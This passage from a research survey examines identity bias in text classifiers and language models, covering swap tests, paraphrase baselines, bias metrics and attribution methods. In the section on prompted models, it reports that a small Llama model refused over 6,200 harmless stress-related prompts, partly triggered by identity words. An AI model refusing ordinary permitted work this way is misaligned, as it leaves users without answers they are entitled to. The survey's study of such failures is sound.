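Before fine-tuning, gender stereotypes about occupations grew slightly with model size in the Wikipedia models, appeared to shrink in the Common Crawl models, and showed no consistent trend in the models trained on both. When the models completed phrases about 50 identity groups, the larger models' completions tended to be more negative. The Common Crawl models' completions were the most negative, and their pretraining text was also more negative about nearly all the groups.

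After the team fine-tuned the models to detect toxicity, the larger models had lower median false-positive rates across the identity terms, whatever the pretraining text, and their rates for different terms were closer together. But "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" were outliers at every size. This is evidence against (b) for most terms, but there is no sign that increasing size solves the problem for the worst-affected ones.

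Steed and colleagues found slight support for (b) on the median term using a ratio of false-positive rates. Ali and colleagues used the false-positive rate itself, which tends to fall as a classifier improves, so both results can be right.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the outliers come from the fine-tuning data, where these terms probably appear more often in toxic sentences. That is doubtful, because they fine-tuned on artificial phrases that Dixon and colleagues made by inserting identity terms into shared templates. If every term fills every template, "gay" is no more common in toxic phrases than any other term, so pretraining is the more likely source. The experiment was also small, with only 8,000 pretraining steps and a largest model the size of the original BERT-base.

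Other studies of fine-tuned models have had similar results. Baldini and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger models to have smaller error gaps, and *Bias Beyond English* (2023) reports that pretrained sentiment models were much less biased than support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The theory that large models memorise exceptions to a shortcut predicts that greater size will do harm mainly when developers give extra weight to small groups, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

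### When a general language model does the classifying

Mekky and colleagues, whose court-case results appeared in the previous section, tested eight general language models by prompting them. They scored fairness from 0 to 1 on each dataset, with higher scores for smaller differences between groups. Four of the datasets show how much the ranking depends on the task:

| Model | Recruitment | Clinical questions | Mental-health posts | Court cases |
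|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 8B | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Claude 4 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The recruitment test comes closest of the four to measuring reliance directly, because the researchers changed only the identity details in each CV and recorded whether the model accepted the candidate. In this test, larger Llama models are fairer and the commercial models are fairest, which is evidence against (b). The order is reversed on the court cases, partly because the Llama models got most cases wrong for everyone. There is no clear order on the mental-health posts, where GPT-4.1 has the lowest score of all, well below the smaller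 GPT-4.1-mini.

Some low fairness scores may reflect refusals to answer rather than biased judgement. On another dataset, of messages about stress, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts, and the empty answers lowered its score. The refusals still depended partly on identity, since words such as "teenager" triggered them.

The comparison also included a reasoning model, o4-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering. It averaged 64.3 out of 100 on the six datasets where Mekky and colleagues judged that bias would do the most harm, compared with 53.9 for the other three commercial models. But it did worse than those models in the less serious areas, by 12.7 points in education, recommendation and translation and by 7.6 in summarisation and chat.

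One of the six serious datasets does not concern identity. It tests whether misleading hints, of the kind that bias doctors' judgement, change a model's diagnosis. Without it, o4-mini averages about 62 and the other models together average about 53. Most of the remaining lead comes from GPT-4.1's poor results, since Claude 4 and GPT-4.1-mini both average about 59. These results are weak evidence that reasoning reduces reliance on identity. One of the paper's most striking examples of an accurate but biased model, DeepSeek-V3, also comes from the hints dataset, so it is not evidence about protected attributes either.

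### Generative models and small classifiers in finance

*Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) compared the two kinds of classifier on one task, labelling financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Three of the models were small and fine-tuned for the task. The other two, FinMA and FinGPT, were generative models with 7 billion parameters, adapted to finance and prompted for a label. The researchers changed words relating to gender, race or the body in 16,969 real sentences, which gave about 125,000 pairs of original and altered sentences.

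Changing one attribute at a time changed the small classifiers' labels on about 0.6% of pairs, FinMA's on 3.99% and FinGPT's on 6.05%. By this measure, the larger models were roughly seven to ten times as sensitive. They also differed from the small classifiers in architecture and in how they produced a label, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

The swaps are also a problem because the word list paired "CEO" with "Assistant" as a change of gender, and news that a CEO has resigned may deserve a different label from news that an assistant has. The published rates for two of the small classifiers, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa, also match on every attribute, which is unlikely for different models and may be an error.

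Even a clean swap of identity terms needs to be compared with edits unrelated to identity, because a model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes will also react to the swap. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. In a second task, identifying occupations from biographies, a clear gender bias remained after the comparison. The financial results lack this comparison, so they cannot show how much of the generative models' sensitivity concerned identity.

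### Fine-tuning and prompting compared directly

In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models, from a RoBERTa with 125 million parameters to a Llama with 13 billion, for a sentiment task and prompted six to do the same task. The test sentences named a racial group explicitly. For example, one was a neutral definition of a cartoonist with "Black" or "White" placed before the job title.

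Most of the fine-tuned models mislabelled sentences about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups in at least one of the three test sets. They also mislabelled such sentences as positive less often. Prompted models showed a similar pattern, but their results varied more between runs. The pattern appeared with both methods and in both large and small models, so neither fine-tuning nor size seems to have caused it.

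Kohankhaki and colleagues think a phrase such as "White cartoonist" may push the models' predictions towards "negative" because it is unusual in pretraining text. People writing in English often mention race only when someone is not white. The researchers do not think that the models are prejudiced against white people. They have not tested their explanation, which would require pretraining a model on text that names race consistently. If they are right, the models did react to the word "White", but that reaction may be a poor guide to how the models treat ordinary writing about white people.

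### Moderation models that flag harmless comments

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven general-purpose models as content moderators on harmless comments from Civil Comments. Larger models tended to flag fewer of these comments than smaller ones did, both among commercial models and among those with downloadable weights. Offensive words raised the false-positive rate in every model, but about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged contained none.

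To see what the remaining mistakes had in common, the team then asked each of three models to describe the likely writer and setting of short comments it had wrongly flagged, and measured how far the descriptions moved towards topics such as politics. GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions moved further than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-3.1 8B, although it made fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues see a parallel with Tal and colleagues' finding, and the evidence has a similar weakness because it describes the remaining mistakes but doesn't show that the topic caused them. GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions may also have moved further simply because they were more specific.

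A second experiment tested causation by placing a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that it came from a discussion of a particular topic. The figures are changes in the false-positive rate, in percentage points, compared with a neutral introduction:

| Topic in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
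| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

GPT-4 Turbo reacted least to every topic, which is evidence against (b) and more direct than the descriptions. But the comparison is imperfect because a model that flags few comments has less room to change, and because the topics do not include race, religion or sex.

### Hiring preferences that changed direction

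Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found a preference for white applicants in an older model but not in 13 newer ones. They gave the 14 general language models pairs of fictitious applications for real entry-level jobs in the US. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, offered a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often to applicants with white-associated names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-associated names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant preference. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

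A reversed preference is still reliance. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, favoured Black-associated names by 1.60 points, so the names affected its decisions about as surely as they affected GPT-3.5-turbo's. Having no average preference does not prove that a model ignores names either. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the applicant with the white-associated name gets an interview, $c$ the number in which only the other applicant does, and $n$ the total number of pairs. Then

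$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{split decisions} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had $b = 871$ and $c = 904$ in 24,024 pairs. Its gap was only −0.14 points, but it split 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. By this measure, eight of the 13 later models were more sensitive to names than GPT-3.5-turbo.

That count is unfair to the later models, however. GPT-3.5-turbo offered interviews to 91% of applicants. Every split pair contains one rejection, and only 9% of applicants were rejections, so at most 18% of pairs could have split. The table compares each model's split decisions with the maximum that its own interview rate allows:

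| Model | Interview rate | Gap (points) | Split decisions | Share of the possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | 4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | 2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | 8% |

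On this measure, GPT-oss-120b is the only later model of the 13 that reacted to names more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The larger Llama reacted much less than the smaller one, but it is also a later version. Both counts overstate reliance on race, because two white-associated names might also receive different decisions.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after pretraining reversed the preference, but they did not test this, and they included only one model from 2023. The fictitious applications have no correct answers, so the results concern newer models and cannot link reliance on identity to accuracy.

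### Models tested in late 2026

Studies from the second half of 2026 show large differences between current models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports a hiring audit of MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The audit found 29 significant differences between demographic groups for Nemotron and none for the other three models.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models as CV screeners: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed options and generate no text. The team added a label stating a demographic group or a name suggesting one to each of 572 CVs and had the models score them from 0 to 100. The labels and names had no significant effect on either GPT model's scores or ranks. JEV did show significant effects, but the largest was only 0.37 points,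 in favour of CVs that stated an African origin over those that stated a North American one.

The GPT models may look fairer only because they are less consistent. When GPT-6 Luna scored the same CV repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.11 points, compared with 0.50 for JEV. If Luna scores each version of a CV once, random variation gives the average difference over 572 CVs a standard error of roughly

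$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 4.11}{\sqrt{572}} \approx 0.24 \text{ points}$$

An effect smaller than about half a point, including one as large as JEV's, would then usually go undetected. Candidates would notice the inconsistency between runs more than such an effect. With the CVs unchanged, an average of 29.6% of Luna's usual top five candidates dropped out in any one run, compared with 18.3% for Sol and 2.9% for JEV.

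Some new models still miss hate speech about women more often than hate speech about other groups. In 2021, researchers found that fine-tuned BERT classifiers missed abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. In tests run in September 2026, Wang and Song found a gap of 4.4 percentage points in DeepSeek Flash, in addition to the gap in Hy4 Preview already mentioned. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful statements about women. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gaps. The definition left out immigrants, and one model missed more of the hateful statements about them when the definition was added.

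## Testing a model by swapping identity terms

Wang and Song could attribute these gaps to the group mentioned in a sentence because they changed only the group. A swap test applies the same method to any classifier by changing only the identity term in a text and recording how the output changes. This measures reliance more directly than a gap in error rates does.

### The procedure

1. Choose identity terms and texts. The texts should resemble those the classifier will handle, and some of the terms should be ones its developers did not use in training.
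2. Make pairs by replacing one identity term with another.
3. Discard any pair in which the swap changes the correct label.
4. Run the classifier on both versions of each text, with the same settings.
5. Compute the average score gap and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.
6. Test whether the differences within pairs are larger than chance would produce.
7. Report the size of the effect as well as its significance.

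The choice of terms matters because developers can train a classifier to pass the test on specific terms. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a toxicity classifier to give similar scores to swapped versions of a comment. Its average score gap was 0.002 on the 35 terms used in training. On terms left out of training, the gap was 0.076, close to an ordinary classifier's 0.091.

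### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues also supplied the usual definition of what a swap test measures. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for text $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of altered versions of that text. The classifier is counterfactually fair, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x).$$

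Counterfactual token fairness is the special case in which $\Phi(x)$ contains only swaps between identity terms on a fixed list. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit.) To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the gaps for each text, and then average over texts:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x)-f(x')|$$

Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They published scores for three more versions, which are enough to work through the calculation:

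| "Some people are ..." | Score | Average gap to the other four | Verdicts that change, with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 of 4 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 | 1 of 4 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 4 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 | 1 of 4 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |

Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raises the score by 0.42 but leaves the verdict unchanged, so the flip rate doesn't count the change. The average gap is larger for "straight" than for "Muslim", even though the classifier scored the sentence about straight people almost perfectly, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment. A tester has to keep the sign of each difference to find out which group the classifier treats worse.

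The same classifier had an average gap of 0.140 on short, harmless comments from a real forum. This supports version (a), that high-scoring models rely on identity terms to some extent, for language classifiers in general. Because the classifier was a convolutional network, the result does not specifically support the claim for fine-tuned models.

### Swaps that change the right answer

A good toxicity classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is an insult. Garg and colleagues call this kind of swap asymmetric. An asymmetric swap can also make a harmless comment toxic, for example by changing "black power" to "white power".

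The researchers worked around asymmetric swaps by measuring harmless and toxic comments separately and relying mainly on the harmless ones. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions, but a comment that is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group may no longer be toxic when it mentions another. The ordinary classifier's gap was 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on harmless ones, but some of that difference may be correct behaviour. The classifier trained to ignore swaps missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric swaps.

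Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, try to find asymmetric swaps automatically. In a post that calls a Muslim a terrorist because of their religion, replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" breaks the stereotype, and the post becomes a less likely thing for anyone to write. They measure this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which estimates the probability of each word $x_i$ from the words before it:

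$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A swapped text $x'$ is kept only if it is at least as likely as the original, $P(x') \ge P(x)$. The original term was the most likely candidate in only 2.9% of about 2 million posts from Gab, so nearly every post had at least one acceptable swap.

They used the filter to choose pairs for training. A tester could also use it to discard pairs, but it's doubtful how well that would work. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) gave annotators 250 sentences, each with two possible swaps, and asked them to pick the swap that better preserved the hate speech and the sentence's likelihood. The annotators, who had co-written the paper, agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

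Likelihood is also a poor guide to whether a swap changes the correct label. It depends partly on how common a term is, so the filter will tend to reject swaps to rare terms even in neutral sentences. It may also reject changing "Muslim" to "Buddhist" in "A Muslim scholar wrote about terrorism" because the combination is unusual, although the sentence is harmless with any religion in it. Discarding every swap that breaks a stereotype removes some of the pairs most likely to show that a classifier relies on stereotypes.

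Both papers measure the score gap on a set of stereotyped sentences, but the first treats a larger gap as better, because swapping identity terms in those sentences changes their meaning, while the second treats a smaller gap as better.

Human review takes longer but checks the label itself. Ravuru and Srivastava had a reviewer check texts that a language model had edited to remove suspected shortcuts. The correct label was unchanged for 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs from a logical inference task.

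### Templates and real texts

Templates avoid much of this trouble. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "I am a [term] person". The tester then knows the correct label in advance and can produce thousands of grammatical pairs. But the result may depend on the template's wording.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and wrote 40 variants with much the same meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa sentiment classifier for a significant gender difference on each template. Thirteen of the 40 variants led to a different conclusion from the original template. The classifier stopped preferring the male version in nine variants, started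 preferring it in three, and switched to preferring the female version in one.

Toxicity results also changed with the wording. The total that Dixon and colleagues use for false positives fell from 7.69 with the original templates to 5.78 with the variants, while the same total for false negatives rose from 1.22 to 2.77. A tester who uses templates therefore needs many wordings of each idea and should report how much the results vary between them.

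Templates can also contain phrases that people rarely write, such as "White cartoonist" in the tests by Kohankhaki and colleagues. Their figures are also relevant to version (b), the claim that top-scoring models rely on identity terms more than weaker ones. For ten fine-tuned models, they report accuracy on one template set and the largest difference between racial groups in how often the model wrongly chose "negative", averaged over three template sets. The more accurate models tended to have smaller differences (correlation about −0.69), and Llama-3-8B had the highest accuracy (82%) and the smallest difference (2 points). This counts against (b), but making fewer mistakes also limits how large the difference between groups can be.

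Real texts are more varied than templates, but a simple word swap often spoils them. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" makes the sentence odd for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a large language model to rewrite real comments under instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In a comment about whether headscarves are a religious requirement, the model changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". A word list of only religion names would have left "headscarves" unchanged.

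Human raters then checked whether each rewrite was fluent, still referred to the original group, deserved the same label and kept roughly the same meaning. Rewriting is more flexible, but it changes more of the text, so more of any change in score may have nothing to do with identity.

### Subtracting a baseline

Even a one-word swap has this problem. To measure it in *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from medical exams in which the patient's gender was not clinically relevant. They swapped every gendered word in each question and counted how often the model's answer changed. Then they went back to the original questions, paraphrased one sentence in each so as to change about the same share of tokens, and counted again:

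| | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by swapping gender | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Answers changed by paraphrasing | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Difference | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| p-value | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Swapping gender terms changed about 137 of the smaller model's 919 answers, and paraphrasing, the baseline, changed about 130. If the swap had no extra effect, a difference at least this large, about seven answers, would arise by chance 27% of the time. Without the baseline, the model would have seemed to rely heavily on gender.

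The baseline also changes the comparison between the models. By the raw flip rate, the smaller model is twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one. After subtraction, only the larger model shows an effect that is distinguishable from paraphrasing, and it is a small one. (The two differences are too close to show that the larger model relies on gender more.)

This weakens some of the evidence against version (b). Jentzsch and Turan found that less accurate classifiers changed their scores more when the gender in a film review changed, but they did not measure how much paraphrases changed the same classifiers' scores. Weaker classifiers may simply be more sensitive to any change in wording.

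The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the identity swap does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. To match a one-token swap, they would change "somewhat" to "fairly" in "a somewhat intense ache". A tester who compared that swap with a heavy rewrite would set the baseline too high and might miss a real effect.

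Other researchers use different baselines. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran a model twice on the same 500 cases, because a language model may not repeat its answers exactly even at its most deterministic setting. However, repetition alone is too weak a baseline. In another medical dataset, Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of them it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its repetition baseline would be close to zero and would reveal almost nothing.

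*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) also replaces random words of the same length, 20 times per text. Its "win rate" is the share of texts on which the targeted swap flips the verdict more often than the random replacements do, and this must exceed 55%. A text can count as a win only if the targeted swap flips its verdict, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. A model whose verdict changed on 30% of name swaps and on no random replacements would miss the threshold, even though it clearly relied on names.

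A paraphrase baseline can also hide real reliance on gender. If a paraphrase changes the meaning slightly, it raises the baseline and may mask a modest effect of gender. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean only that the test failed to distinguish the swap from a paraphrase, not that the model ignores gender. They also checked that the method could detect an obvious effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

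### Choosing what to measure

Smaller effects may change a model's scores without changing its classifications. Yang and colleagues used a general language model to classify each of 4,472 biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Swapping gender changed the classification only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. Few classifications changed because the model's probabilities were usually too far from 50% for a shift of this size to reverse them. The shift was almost the same in a model a quarter of the size (0.52, compared with 0.49 in the larger model).

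*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) shows how much the results depend on such choices. It reduces 22 published measures of bias to three general forms, which compare groups in pairs, compare each group with a background such as the whole test set, or compare all groups at once. Each measure also needs a base quantity, such as the false-positive rate or the probability of a class, and a rule for comparing it, such as a difference or a ratio.

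Measures with almost the same name can disagree. Seshadri and colleagues computed two totals, called the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference. On one fine-tuned sentiment classifier, Czarnowska and colleagues found a prominent bias for the term "cis" with the false negative measure but none with the false positive measure. The classifier misjudged positive sentences about cisgender people more often than other positive sentences, but its error rate on negative sentences about them was normal.

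The five scores for "Some people are ..." show the same problem within swap tests:

| Summary of the five scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Average difference between pairs | 0.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 |
| Range from lowest to highest | 0.96 |
| Share of pairs with different verdicts | 40% |

All four describe the same classifier on the same sentence, so a published "bias score" means little without its formula. Ratios need particular care because they can make a small difference look large. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of texts about one group and 0.4% of texts about another, the ratio is 4 but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend choosing the base quantity according to which mistake does harm, using at least one measure based on verdicts and one based on probabilities, and reporting each group separately.

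A significance test answers a different question, as the competition entries that Kiritchenko and Mohammad studied showed. Some standardised effect sizes have a similar weakness. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swapped details in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, uses the paired version of Cohen's $d$:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change within each pair. If a swap raises every toxicity score by about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005, then $d_z$ is 2, which looks very large even though the scores rose by only about one percentage point. With 100 pairs, random variation between runs alone produced an average $d_z$ of about 0.09. Reports should therefore give the average change in score, in its original units, beside $d_z$.

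The number of independent pairs is often smaller than it looks, because many texts share a template or the same two names. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested a search system with five swap pairs for each type of edit. Its proposed sign of name bias was no stronger for names than for nonsense words. The sign was significantly stronger for nonsense words when the analysis treated every test as independent, but that difference disappeared when it resampled whole groups of related tests.

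### Statistical and causal gaps

A swap test and a comparison of error rates can disagree about the same classifier, even about which gender it favours. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, compare the two kinds of measure on classifiers that identify occupations from biographies. For an occupation $y$, the statistical gap compares women's biographies with men's. The causal gap compares two versions of every biography, one with female words and one with male words:

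$$S_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female},\, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male},\, Y=y)$$

$$C_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(G=\text{female}),\, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(G=\text{male}),\, Y=y)$$

The notation $do$ means that the tester sets the gendered words instead of leaving them as written. In fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT models, the causal gap was closer to zero for nearly all of the 28 occupations. For a few, such as DJs and pastors in the ALBERT model, the two gaps had opposite signs.

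Improving one gap did not reliably improve the other. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments in four ways. The figures show how much more often, in percentage points, it caught toxic comments with a female subject than with a male one:

| Training data | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| With gender-swapped copies added | −2.6 | +0.4 |
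| With under-represented groups repeated | +2.2 | +5.2 |
| Both changes | −1.1 | +0.4 |

The first classifier caught a smaller share of the toxic comments about women than of those about men. Yet changing the male words in a toxic comment to female ones made the classifier more likely to catch it. This could happen if the toxic comments about women in the data were harder to recognise for other reasons. Adding swapped copies to the training data nearly removed the causal gap but hardly affected the statistical one. Repeating examples more than doubled the causal gap. The statistical gaps varied by up to about two points between training runs, so their exact order is uncertain.

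A classifier can thus pass a swap test and still make more mistakes on one group's texts. Anyone judging a high-scoring model needs both the swap test, which isolates the effect of the identity terms, and each group's error rate, which measures how often the model misclassifies that group's actual texts.

### What a swap test cannot see

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the test's largest blind spot with a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. They set the weights of all gendered words to zero. The causal gap became exactly zero for every occupation, because the classifier now scored the two versions of each biography identically. But the statistical gap remained for most occupations, because the other words in the biographies still differed between women and men, and some of them can act as proxies for gender.

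Swap tests are even worse at detecting bias against a dialect. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, a text with none of the listed terms has no swapped versions, so it is left out of the calculation. A harmless post in African American English may name no group, and a classifier could flag every such post and still have a score gap of zero. A tester could rewrite the posts in another dialect, but this would change many words at once and make a fair baseline hard to build. Yang and colleagues tried to match the size of edits that changed more than 20% of a text's tokens, and came within half a percentage point in only 43 of 196 attempts.

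Swapping identity terms also fails to detect a penalty that all the terms share. One of Garg and colleagues' classifiers replaced every identity term on its list with the same placeholder, so it gave "Some people are gay", "Some people are straight", "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim" the same toxicity score, 0.61. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags all four harmless sentences. Comparing each sentence with a version that has no identity term, such as "Some people are left-handed", could reveal the shared penalty.

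## Testing a model by its explanations and internal workings

A swap test covers only the terms on the tester's list. Attribution gives every word in a text a score for how much it contributed to the prediction, so it can point to words the tester did not think of, including proxies.

### How attribution works

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one word at a time and records how the output changes. If $x_{-i}$ is the text $x$ without word $i$, that word's score is

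$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Suppose a classifier gives "My gay neighbours are lovely" a toxicity score of 0.70. With invented figures, occlusion might give:

| Word removed | New toxicity score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.69 | +0.01 |
| gay | 0.15 | +0.55 |
| neighbours | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| are | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| lovely | 0.85 | −0.15 |

The word "gay" accounts for most of the toxicity score, and "lovely" lowers it. The attributions don't have to add up to 0.70, because words can affect the output jointly.

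Gradient methods avoid running the classifier once per word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if each number changed slightly. The tester has to combine a word's gradients into one score. If a word had only two, 0.3 and −0.4, their mean would be −0.05, which would make the word seem unimportant. Their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, would be 0.5. The norm measures how sensitive the output is to the word, but not in which direction. Some variants multiply each gradient by the corresponding number, and integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

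A tester can list a model's most influential words by averaging each word's scores over all the texts that contain it and sorting the results. If "gay" scores 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05 in three comments, its average is 0.30. (The 400 words that Greco and colleagues checked for identity terms also came from attribution.) A word that appears only once can top such a list by chance, and a word with positive scores in some texts and negative scores in others can average nearly zero.

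### Spotting biased predictions

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution reveals bias in hate-speech detection. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted the general language models Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The models classified comments from Civil Comments and Jigsaw that mentioned a race, gender or religion. The researchers compared 16 variants of attribution, including occlusion, gradients and attention weights (which measure how much a model draws on one word when processing another).

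For each comment, they took the largest absolute score of any identity term as the measure of reliance. They then swapped the identity terms and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class changed. If attribution works, the comments with high scores should also be the ones on which the swap has a large effect. These are some of the correlations for race in Civil Comments:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
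|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. That is reasonable for BERT, but for Qwen3-4B a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Occlusion also has an advantage in this comparison because both it and the swap test alter the identity term.

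Even a modest correlation can help a tester decide which predictions to check. The team flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient norms. Swapping race moved the flagged predictions by 5.02 percentage points on average and the others by 0.09. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers worked far worse. Its answer was yes for only 86 predictions, and swapping race moved those less than the rest.

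A small study with human annotators found that an explanation can be easy to interpret and still unhelpful for judging bias. Annotators looked at attributions for 48 comments and rated how biased each prediction seemed. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the swap results when they saw absolute occlusion scores, but at 0.12 when they saw the method they found easiest to interpret.

### Choosing the fairer of several models

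Testing version (b), the claim that top-scoring models rely more on identity terms, requires a measure that means the same thing in every model. Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution provides one. They used seven versions of each fine-tuned model, one trained normally and six with methods meant to reduce bias. For each prompted model, they used four versions with different prompts. They ranked the versions by average attribution to identity terms on a validation set, then compared the ranking with the results of swap tests on a separate test set.

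For comparison, the researchers also ranked the versions by a swap test on the validation set. This simple test ranked the versions of the prompted models perfectly, and no attribution method consistently matched it. Some methods did well in particular cases, such as the gradient norm for race and religion in BERT, but a tester would not know in advance which method to trust. The researchers advise against using attribution to select models. They suggest that debiasing changes the attributions, so scores from two versions cannot be compared.

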